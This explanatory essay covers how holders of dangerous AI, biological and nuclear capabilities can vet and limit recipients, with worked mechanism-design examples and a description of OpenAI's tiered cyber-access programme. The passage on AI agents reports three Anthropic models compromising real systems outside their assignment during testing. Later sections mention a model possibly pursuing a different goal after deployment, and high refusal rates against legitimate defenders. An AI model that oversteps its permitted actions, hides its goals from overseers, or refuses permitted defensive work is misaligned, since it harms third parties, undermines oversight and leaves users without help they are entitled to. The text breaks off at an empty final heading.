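# How to distribute dangerous capabilities when no recipient can be certified safe

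## What the allocation problem is

A dangerous capability is a tool, material or body of knowledge that does good when most people use it but severe harm when a few do. Whoever controls one has to decide who else may use it, in what form, on what terms and for how long. This allocation problem is hard because only the applicants know what they intend to do with the capability.

The *holder* is the party that controls the capability and decides who gets it, usually a company or laboratory and sometimes a state. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes the US government taking over this decision from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House calls the arrangement voluntary. A *recipient* is a person or organisation to whom the holder has given access, and a *misuser* is an applicant or recipient who would use the capability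 to cause serious harm. A party's *type* is what it knows about itself that the holder cannot see, above all its intentions. Most of the damage a misuser does falls on people who never applied for the capability. Economists call such an effect on people who had no say an *externality*.

AI models that find software flaws are the newest example, and they can help maintainers repair those flaws or intruders exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), Carter and Butchello warn that a tool that helps vaccine developers by predicting how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could also help someone design a worse variant. Nuclear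 technology is the oldest of the three. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that are enough for a bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021).

In the nuclear case, a holder can at least measure how close a recipient has come to a weapon. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched up to 5%, while weapons-grade material is enriched above 90% (WTOP, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, 2026). Nobody can similarly measure what a user of a software or biology model intends to do.

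Current practice varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. In April 2026, AI companies began restricting their strongest cyber and life-science models to vetted users, R&D World reported. Nuclear technology is covered by the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them to anyone. Every party keeps a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and in return states without the weapons must accept international inspection of their nuclear material.

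The treaty also shows that access is rarely all or nothing. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between include access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes the decision as which groups should have what styles of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. Stricter limits on one of these can make up for looser limits on another. In Carter and Butchello's framework, any identifiable, legitimate user may use a medium-risk biological tool through an API, where the developer can monitor use. Someone who wants the full model must also show why they need it, because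 a developer probably can't take back a model once it has been released openly.

### A standing example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten months of access to a capability, and 10 of them are misusers. An honest recipient produces 0.1 units of benefit a month, or 1 unit in total. A misuser causes 50 units of harm a month, or 500 in total. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio means that one misuser who keeps access for all ten months cancels the benefit from 500 honest recipients.

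If the holder admits everyone, the total is 990 − 5,000 = −4,010, even though 99% of the applicants are honest. If it refuses everyone, the total is 0. If it could admit the 990 honest applicants and refuse the 10 misusers, the total would be 990. No holder can do this reliably, because misusers can imitate honest applicants and any procedure is limited in what it can decide about future behaviour. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the page where security professionals apply for the company's most capable cyber models, says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The practical question is how much of the 990 an imperfect mechanism can capture.

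The example favors caution in at least one way. It gives refusing everyone a score of 0, which assumes that misusers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption for AI models and treats restriction as a delay, which may last longer for defenders than for well-funded attackers.

Commey also models why a holder's own interest is a poor guide to allocation. In the model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus χ, the share of the total harm that it bears itself, multiplied by that harm. For example, if open access produced a benefit of 990 and a harm of 5,000, a laboratory that collected a tenth of the benefit as profit and bore a hundredth of the harm would earn 99 and bear 50 of the harm. It would gain 49 overall, even though the total harm would exceed the total benefit by 4,010.

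### Why the holder cannot simply ask

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with choosing rules for people who have private information and look after their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) summarises his definition of a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. An access programme fits this definition well, since applicants send application forms, identity documents and usage reports, and the outcome is a level of access.

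A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when telling the truth serves each party at least as well as lying. Asking applicants on a form whether they intend harm, and refusing those who tick "yes", is not incentive compatible, because a misuser gets ten months of access by lying and nothing by telling the truth. To fix this, the holder has to make lying less rewarding, for example by demanding evidence that a liar would struggle to produce or by penalizing lies that are discovered later.

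Applicants can also walk away. Economists capture this with a *participation constraint*, which requires that taking part leave no one worse off than staying out. In the standing example, an honest recipient who keeps the whole unit of benefit will tolerate at most one unit of burden from paperwork, delay and exposure of confidential work. A misuser may value access far more and so tolerate a greater burden. A more burdensome procedure can therefore drive off honest applicants first, leaving the holder with a higher share of misusers in the pool.

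In many settings, a mechanism that meets these two requirements cannot reach a fully efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The Academy's survey reports that Hurwicz proved this in 1972 for a standard exchange economy. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Academy's account for lay readers, gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally they would trade whenever Peter values the piano more than Erika does. But Erika gains by asking for more than her true valuation and Peter by offering less, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint when Peter's offer is at least Erika's asking price, the best they can do is to trade only when Peter's valuation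 exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. This gets them about 84% of the possible gains, and no other mechanism would get them more.

The high figure of 84% in the piano example is encouraging, but access problems lack a deterrent that the example has. Erika exaggerates only moderately because asking too high a price would lose her the sale. A misuser who copies an honest application word for word risks nothing unless the holder of the capability has made copying risky.

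All of this assumes that the holder will follow its own rules. *Commitment* is the holder's ability to bind itself in advance to rules it may later want to break. With full commitment, the revelation principle applies: a mechanism in which people report their types and have no reason to lie can achieve any outcome that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain why this can fail without full commitment. If the designer cannot promise not to react to what it learns, people may have good reason to misreport. Suppose a holder offers leniency to recipients who report their own accidents. Once it receives a report, cutting the recipient off looks like the safe choice. Recipients expect this and stop reporting. To the usual two constraints, Doval and Skreta add a third, that the designer's later choices must be ones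 it would still want to make given what it has learned by then. A holder that cannot bind itself should therefore count only on promises and threats it would want to carry out when the time comes.

### Three aims, and where they part

Researchers need a goal before they can look for the best mechanism. For dangerous capabilities, the goal is in dispute. Kembery and colleagues list how to weigh risks against benefits under uncertainty as one of the questions that research on model access has overlooked. A holder might reasonably adopt any of three aims.

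The most familiar is the highest expected value: multiply each outcome by its probability, add up, and choose the option with the largest total. Commey scores each release policy *r* in this way:

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b is the flow of benefit at time t, H is the flow of expected harm, ρ is the discount rate for later effects, and I is a one-time loss from anything irreversible, such as copies of a model that can't be recalled. The −4,010 for open access is the same sum with ρ and I set to zero, which leaves 99 units of benefit minus 500 of harm each month for ten months. The weak point is that Commey's model requires the analyst to put a number on catastrophe, and the ranking is only as good as that number.

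A holder who distrusts such figures may prefer to cap the chance of catastrophe. It discards every option that exceeds the cap and picks the most beneficial of the rest. The third aim is least regret, which decision theorists call minimax regret. For each way the world might be, the holder works out how far each option falls short of the best option for that world. It then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This needs no probabilities for the different worlds.

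All three can differ in the standing example. Suppose the holder can run a narrow programme, open to 200 honest applicants it already knows well. Each misuser has a 0.1% chance of getting in. The holder could instead run a broad programme that screens applicants by their documents and admits 800 honest ones. Each misuser's chance of passing this screen is 1% if misusers imitate honest applicants clumsily and 30% if they do it skilfully. The holder thinks skilled imitation is 20% likely. Everyone admitted to either programme stays for the full ten months.

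| Option | Value if imitation is clumsy | Value if imitation is skilled | Expected value | Chance that at least one misuser gets in | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 750 |
| Narrow programme | 195 | 195 | 195 | about 1% | 555 |
| Broad programme | 750 | −700 | 460 | about 27% | 895 |

Different decision rules lead to different choices on the same facts. The broad programme has the highest expected value. The narrow one has the smallest maximum regret, which is the 555 units it forgoes if imitation turns out to be clumsy. A holder that counts a single misuser with full access as a catastrophe, and caps the chance of that at 0.5%, must refuse everyone.

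None of these answers is very robust. The expected-value choice depends on the 20% estimate for skilled imitation, and a holder who put it above about 38% would switch to the narrow programme. The holder who refused everyone would also switch to that programme if the ceiling rose from 0.5% to 2%, and it is hard to justify one figure over the other. Least regret doesn't require an estimate for imitation, but it gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so the result depends heavily on which scenarios the holder agrees to consider. Expected value is the natural choice when a holder has some record to estimate from. The other two become more attractive as the estimates get worse and the losses harder to undo.

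### The parts of a mechanism

Whatever their aim, holders have a fairly small set of tools. *Vetting* means checking applicants before they get access, and its characteristic error is the *false refusal*, turning away an applicant who would have used the capability well. *Auditing* means checking what recipients do after they get access, so that a misuser whom the holder catches and cuts off after two months does 100 units of harm instead of 500. Under *staged access*, the holder opens the capability to successive groups and decides how to proceed between stages, much as OpenAI says it will keep expanding its cyber programme "as we learn". Giving defenders priority is meant to create a *defensive window*, a period in which defenders have the capability and attackers do not. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches to this for AI developers, called Promote Access, Manage Access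 and Deny by Default. Reversibility depends on *recall*, the holder's power to end a recipient's use after granting access. Recall limits *cumulative harm*, which grows with the time a misuser keeps access, but not *one-shot harm*, which a single use completes before anyone can react. Financial incentives, such as prices, deposits and liability for damage, shift part of the externality back onto the people whose choices cause it.

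## Why no mechanism can certify future behaviour

To certify a recipient, a holder would have to know before granting access that the recipient will never misuse the capability. There are four obstacles to this. Misusers can imitate honest applicants, honest recipients can change their minds later, and access can spread to people the holder never considered. When the recipient is a computer program, there are also mathematical limits on what any checking procedure can establish. These limits probably constrain holders less than the other three obstacles do, although they sound the most final.

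### Misusers can copy honest applicants

Insurers get customers to sort themselves by offering a choice of terms. Careful drivers tend to pick a low premium with a high deductible, because they expect few accidents. A holder might hope to do the same by offering several sets of access terms, so that honest applicants choose one and misusers choose another or leave.

Take two types of applicant from the standing example. An honest one gains 0.1 units from each month of access. Suppose a misuser gains 0.5 units a month for itself, quite apart from the harm it does to others. Each item on the menu combines a number of months, t, with a burden, c, such as a fee or paperwork, that costs both types the same. If honest applicants choose item H and misusers choose item M, neither type can prefer the other's item:

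0.1 t_H − c_H ≥ 0.1 t_M − c_M

0.5 t_M − c_M ≥ 0.5 t_H − c_H

Adding the two lines cancels the burdens and leaves t_M ≥ t_H. On any menu of this kind, misusers get at least as many months of access as honest applicants. The same is true whenever misusers value access more than honest applicants do. If both types value it equally, they rank the items identically, so the menu cannot separate them.

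The solution is a term that reduces a misuser's payoff more than an honest applicant's. The table compares five offers for ten months of access. In the fourth, the holder monitors how recipients use the capability. Everyone loses 0.2 units from reduced confidentiality, and the holder has a 25% chance of catching a misuser and imposing a penalty of 20 units. In the fifth, the holder offers only a restricted version, such as one limited to scanning the applicant's own software. This version is worth 0.9 units to an honest applicant and 0.2 to a misuser.

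| Offer | Honest applicant's net gain | Misuser's net gain | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1 | 5 | Both |
| Burden of 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Both |
| Burden of 2 | −1 | 3 | Misusers only |
| Monitoring with a penalty | 0.8 | −0.2 | Honest applicants only |
| Limited version, burden of 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Honest applicants only |

So the offers can separate honest recipients only from misusers whose expected gain is below some level. A misuser who expects to gain 50 units would accept the fourth offer, and the penalty does little to deter someone no court can reach. The limited version also shuts out honest researchers whose job is to test other people's systems.

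Asking for more information helps only if misusers and legitimate recipients would supply different information. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) groups several theorems under indistinguishability. When different hidden states produce the same observations, no amount of data can distinguish them. A security professional who plans to sell the vulnerabilities she finds may have the same employer, qualifications and references as a colleague who plans to report them. Imitation is usually imperfect, so vetting catches some misusers and its error rate is worth measuring.

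### Honest recipients can change

Now suppose that vetting is perfect, so the holder admits only the 990 honest applicants. At the end of every month, each recipient has a 0.1% chance of becoming a misuser, perhaps because an employee develops a grudge or a firm changes owners. Over ten months, the programme would accumulate about 44 months of misuse, each doing 50 units of harm, and its total would fall from 990 to about −1,240. The programme has a positive total only if the monthly chance of turning is below about 0.044%.

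Better vetting cannot fix this, because there is no bad intention to find when the recipient applies. Any certificate is therefore temporary, but the holder can limit how long a change goes unnoticed. If it removed every turned recipient after a single month of misuse, the same programme would do more good than harm, finishing about 540 units ahead.

### Access can spread beyond the recipient

Holders usually approve organisations, but the people who use the capability are employees, contractors and suppliers. This gap undermined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations under the project. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private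 online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

The outsiders got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a person working for a contractor appears to have been involved. Bloomberg's account relies on one unnamed source and documentation, but the group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access seems well established.

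What the group did with the model is less certain. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's finding that they used it for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. They reportedly described themselves as curious. But *Anthropic investigating claim of unauthorised access to Mythos AI tool*, a summary of BBC reporting from the Observatorio Global at the university UDLAP, adds that they avoided hacking tasks to lower the chance of detection. If so, unauthorised users who were trying to go unnoticed sent two weeks of innocent-looking requests, and a holder who judged them by those requests alone would have had little reason for concern.

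Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had reached beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April, in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that the group reportedly still had access. The news site VKTR noted around the same time that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut them off.

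David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. With 200 people, it is about 18%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but a leak to a group of hobbyists is weak evidence for that.

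Access can spread through carelessness or curiosity, and some account holders illicitly resell it. In every case, the person who ends up with the capability never applied for it, so vetting applicants more strictly helps only indirectly. Limiting how many people have access, and checking vendors' security as well as partners', addresses the problem more directly.

### Recipients that are programs

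A recipient may also be an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts with little supervision. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes such agents doing harm outside their assignment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and during security exercises there, three Anthropic models compromised real systems at three organisations.

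Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what we can certify about a program, even though its code can be inspected in a way that a person cannot. The theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which are properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions.

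*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct proof that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm. The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops on I. A checker that always predicted harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

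So no screening tool can judge every possible program correctly from its code. But holders do not have to screen every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes this point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers routinely establish what particular programs will do.

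Melo and colleagues also describe how to build programs that a holder could check. One method is to start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Another is to pass each output through a judge, a second program that replaces any forbidden output with a harmless default. This works only if the model is certain to stop, since the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed amount of computation, but an agent that runs the same network in a loop may not, so the designer has to add a hard limit on the number of steps.

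Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restricted designs are of any use for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, because they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs on input as complex as the world. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, from April 2026, similarly argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. CSER replies that even a very capable system could do without arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

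For access decisions, the harder problem is defining what the judge should forbid, which Melo and colleagues concede is the main practical difficulty. A description of a software flaw is the same text whether the reader repairs the flaw or exploits it. A provably correct filter can guarantee which outputs a program produces, but not what people do with them.

### A claimed proof that safe distribution is impossible

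*The Fundamental Impossibility of Safe Capability Distribution* (2025), an unsigned draft that credits Anthropic's model Claude as a contributor, tries to extend Rice's theorem to the whole allocation problem. It calls a distribution safe if agents use their capabilities to improve overall welfare, no agent uses them to deliberately harm others, and the distribution stays stable over time. Its theorem is that no computable mechanism can, in general, guarantee a safe distribution among two or more agents with arbitrary goals.

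The proof sketch has four steps. First, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether two agents with the same capabilities will behave equivalently. Second, without such a test, no mechanism can distinguish agents who will do good from those who will do harm. Third, agents may change their goals later. Fourth, the number of possible combinations of agents and capabilities grows exponentially, so nobody can check them all.

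The theorem is false as stated, because a mechanism that gives the capability to nobody meets the draft's conditions. With no recipients, nobody can use an assigned capability for harm, and the distribution can stay the same forever. The condition about improving welfare also holds, but only because there is no recipient to violate it. The draft says that withholding capabilities causes suffering too, but its definition of safety doesn't count that suffering. Repairing the theorem would mean also requiring some minimum benefit.

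Adding that requirement would not fix the proof. A holder needs to know whether a given program stays within limits, and it can refuse whenever it is unsure. It doesn't need to know whether two agents behave equivalently, since two harmless programs can do entirely different things. Suppose that 1,000 programs apply, 10 of them harmful, and that a checker admits only those it can prove harmless. If it finds proofs for 300, the holder admits 300 harmless programs and no harmful ones, but wrongly refuses 690 harmless ones. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but it allows one whose only errors are refusals of harmless programs.

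The theorem also has no bearing on how often a given program does harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could at best bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. One such method is repeated testing. A program that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs has a less than 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without an incident, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. The inference also requires that the program behave in use as it does in tests. Melo and colleagues note that a large model could in theory pursue the intended goal during training and a different one after deployment, which brings back the problem of mimicry.

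The draft lists probabilistic guarantees among its open questions, yet it also asserts that distributing capabilities "guarantees misuse-based suffering". That claim does not follow even from the draft's own theorem, because being unable to guarantee that nobody will misuse a capability does not make misuse certain.

The argument from Rice's theorem also doesn't carry over easily to people, whom the draft treats as computational processes like any other. The theorem is about what an algorithm can work out from a program's complete code, and a holder has no such code for a human applicant. The holder lacks information, and the mimicry argument already explains why asking more questions may not supply it.

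### Bounding the risk

As Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude, deductive impossibility results deny guarantees of 100%. They leave open how close a holder can get. For cumulative harm, a rough upper bound on the expected total combines the first three obstacles:

Expected harm ≤ D × [aT + N(h + ℓ) × T(T − 1)/2]

In the formula, D is the harm one misuser does each month, T is the number of months, N is the number of honest recipients and a is the expected number of misusers admitted at the start. The highest plausible monthly chance that an honest recipient becomes a misuser is h, and the highest plausible monthly chance that a recipient's access reaches one outside misuser is ℓ. The formula assumes that the holder catches nobody before the programme ends.

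The narrow programme from the standing example has 200 honest recipients, and each of the 10 misusers has a 0.1% chance of admission. If h and ℓ are both 0.01%, expected harm over ten months is at most 95 units, against a benefit of about 200, so the benefit exceeds the harm even though the holder has certified nobody. Misusers who got through vetting account for 5 of the 95 units, and later changes and leaks account for the other 90. This suggests that a holder with decent vetting should focus next on what happens after admission. Shortening access to five months would halve the benefit but cut the expected harm by about three-quarters.

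These bounds are only as reliable as the evidence for the rates. On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a risk assessment for one model. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sets out specific pathways by which that model might cause harm, and undecidability over all programs does not rule out this kind of analysis. Three days later, the company corrected its description of the red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), which had covered one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system. A bound based on the original wording would have been too optimistic. Rates can also rise when a capability becomes more valuable, because misusers have more reason to try.

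A low expected harm may still be unacceptable when a single use can be catastrophic. In the narrow programme, the chance that at least one misuser gets access during the ten months is about 31%. The earlier figure of about 1% counted only misusers who had access at the start. A 31% chance may be tolerable for cumulative harm, since most of these misusers would have the capability for only part of the period. For one-shot harm, a holder that wanted to keep the chance below 2% would need h and ℓ to be about 35 times lower, and strong enough evidence to show that they were.

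## Vetting applicants before they get access

Vetting mainly affects a, the term in that bound for the expected number of misusers who have access from the start. A holder might check identities, interview applicants or search criminal records. Any such procedure can refuse an honest applicant or admit a misuser, and a holder can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

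### Error rates and base rates

Let p be the share of misusers among applicants, s the chance that an honest applicant passes, and f the chance that a misuser passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the proportion of misusers among the people who get in:

Share of misusers among recipients = pf / [pf + (1 − p)s]

In the standing example, 1% of applicants are misusers (p = 1%). Suppose 95% of honest applicants and 10% of misusers pass the vetting. Misusers then make up about 0.11% of recipients. Out of 1,000 applicants, the holder admits on average 940.5 honest ones and one misuser, for an expected total of 940.5 − 500 = 440.5. Admitting everyone would give −4,010, so even a fairly crude test helps a lot.

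The total can differ widely from this average, however. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that no misuser gets in, which makes the total about 940, and a 65% chance that at least one does. There is a 26% chance that two or more get in, and the programme then does more harm than good.

The test also refuses 58.5 people on average, 49.5 of them honest. Only 5% of honest applicants fail, but honest applicants outnumber misusers 99 to 1, so about 85% of the people refused would have used the capability well. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, and a holder that treated it as proof, for example by circulating a blacklist, would mostly harm innocent people.

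Appeals are the obvious remedy, but they can make the outcome worse. If everyone who fails may retake the same test, and the second result is independent of the first, nearly all honest applicants get in, but so do 19% of misusers, and the expected total drops from 440.5 to 37.5. An appeal therefore needs to bring in new evidence rather than repeat the same test.

Holders rarely know p. With the same test, the total turns negative once 19 of the 1,000 applicants are misusers instead of 10. A holder could easily be off by that much, and p may also rise as a capability becomes more powerful and attracts more people who want to misuse it.

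### Where to set the pass mark

Most vetting produces something like a score, and the holder decides how high a score to require. Suppose that the scores of honest applicants and of misusers each follow a bell curve, with the same width but different averages, and that the curves lie far enough apart to give the 95% and 10% above. Moving the pass mark then has these effects:

| Honest applicants who pass | Misusers who pass | Honest applicants refused | Chance that at least one misuser gets in | Expected total |
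|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 27% | 10 | 96% | −391 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 65% | 441 |
| 90% | 5% | 99 | 40% | 641 |
| 80% | 1.9% | 198 | 17% | 699 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 495 | 2% | 486 |

The best pass mark admits about 82% of honest applicants, for a net benefit of about 701. Compared with a mark that admits 95% of them, it refuses about 130 more honest people and keeps out fewer than one more misuser on average. That is worthwhile only because one misuser cancels the benefit from 500 honest recipients. A holder that capped the chance of admitting any misuser at 2% would have to refuse half of the honest applicants.

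The lower rows depend on the assumption that even the most convincing misusers score worse than typical honest applicants. If just one of the ten can imitate an honest applicant perfectly, that person is as likely to pass as an honest applicant, and the expected total can't exceed about 313 at any pass mark.

Adding a different kind of check can do more than raising the mark. Suppose applicants must pass two independent tests, each with the original error rates. About 893 honest applicants and 0.1 misusers get in, and the total rises to about 843. But if both tests rely on the same document, such as a passport, a forgery that fools one will fool the other. The second test then stops no more misusers and only turns away more honest applicants, so the total falls to about 393, which is worse than with one test.

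### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI runs the largest programme for vetting users of a dangerous AI capability, among those that have published their rules in any detail. It began on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company wanted to check users as well as their requests. Someone who tells a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be patching their own software or preparing to attack someone else's. A filter that checks only the request has to refuse some honest users or help some attackers.

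At first, OpenAI's programme checked individuals' identities automatically and let a limited set of organisations use more permissive models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added access levels, so that customers who did more to show they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

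OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked for a program to exploit the flaw, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a smaller group, wrote a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy. The request did not show that the user had permission to attack that site, so safety at the top level depends heavily on whether OpenAI judged the user correctly.

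In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, complied with 95.0%.

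So a misuser who gets into Blue gains very little help with this kind of work, while one who gets into Red gains nearly all the available help. Blue also gives access to other useful abilities, including finding vulnerabilities, so vetting mistakes there still matter. But the gap is a good reason to vet the two tiers differently. If a misuser in the standing example could do only a tenth as much harm, the best pass mark would let through about 95% of honest applicants instead of 82%.

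OpenAI has since added another level. It announced OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, and organisations need separate approval to use that model even if they already have Red. At the end of November, OpenAI's rules worked as follows:

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | General models with ordinary safeguards, suitable for secure code review, patching and threat modelling |
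| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations, and approved individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response; the newest models keep ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with occasional exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised attacks and vulnerability research |
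| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval and a verified security setup | GPT-6 Cyber |

Applicants describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. On OpenAI's form for companies, the person applying must also pass a government ID check. The company must warrant that its answers are true and report important changes. Since 1 September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

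The identity check gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, the warranty gives it grounds to cut off a customer who lied, and the hardware key makes it harder for a thief to use an honest member's account. None of these checks reveals what an applicant intends. The description of planned work comes closest, but someone planning misuse can copy it from an honest application.

Approved members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI forbids credential theft, data theft and the deployment of malware at every level. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. This limits accidental use but would not stop someone inside an approved company from misusing them.

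Outsiders cannot estimate from OpenAI's published figures how often its vetting wrongly approves or wrongly refuses applicants. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. But the company's announcements from February to September don't report how many applicants it refused, or how many approved users it caught abusing their access.

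There is better evidence that honest users run into refusals after they have passed vetting. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI said that security researchers had complained. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading AI models. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra, a stronger model, would also block some legitimate defensive work.

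A holder could measure its error rates without waiting for an attack. It could estimate f by paying testers to apply under false pretences. If 30 such applicants all failed, the holder could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of equally skilled impostors would pass. It could estimate s by investigating a random sample of refused applicants more thoroughly and counting how many it should have admitted. The holder would still learn little about its chances of catching a foreign intelligence service with far better forgeries than the testers had, but it would learn more from either method than from a count of approvals.

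### Tying outputs to credentials

Daybreak attaches permissions mainly to accounts and models. A finer-grained design would attach them to particular outputs. The system would sort each request by subject and danger, and release a sensitive answer only to a user with the matching verified credential. For example, a security tester could get exploit code but not the details about viruses that a virologist could get.

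The main advantage is that each vetting mistake exposes less. Suppose the harm in the standing example were divided evenly among five fields, and each recipient had a credential only for the field they needed. On average, one misuser gets in, and that person would do 100 units of harm instead of 500, raising the expected total from 440.5 to 840.5. Real misusers would choose the most harmful field they could get into, so the gain would be smaller but could still be substantial.

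The design also introduces a new source of error, because the system has to judge which requests are dangerous. If it mistakes a dangerous request for a routine one, it won't require a credential, and anyone can get the answer. A patient user can try to cause this mistake by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions. Even when the system does require a credential, most existing ones, such as a degree in microbiology, are much better evidence of competence than of good intentions, and competence makes a misuser more dangerous.

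Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose the opposite approach of classifying entire AI systems. Anyone could use deliberately limited systems for learning, even anonymously. To use more capable systems for research, people would have to register and, as capability rises, prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and the operator would log their activity. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to set the tiers, since developers who classify their own systems face no outside check.

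This is simpler to run, because nobody has to judge individual requests. But Toh and Jain place a system in the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, whether capability, autonomy, the field it serves, or its intended use and safety record. A general model that was dangerous only in cybersecurity could therefore become unavailable to someone who wanted help with a tax form. Output-level credentials would avoid this kind of false refusal if the system classified requests well. Daybreak is a workable compromise for now, since ordinary users keep the general model and only its riskiest uses require vetting.

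### The Select Agent Program

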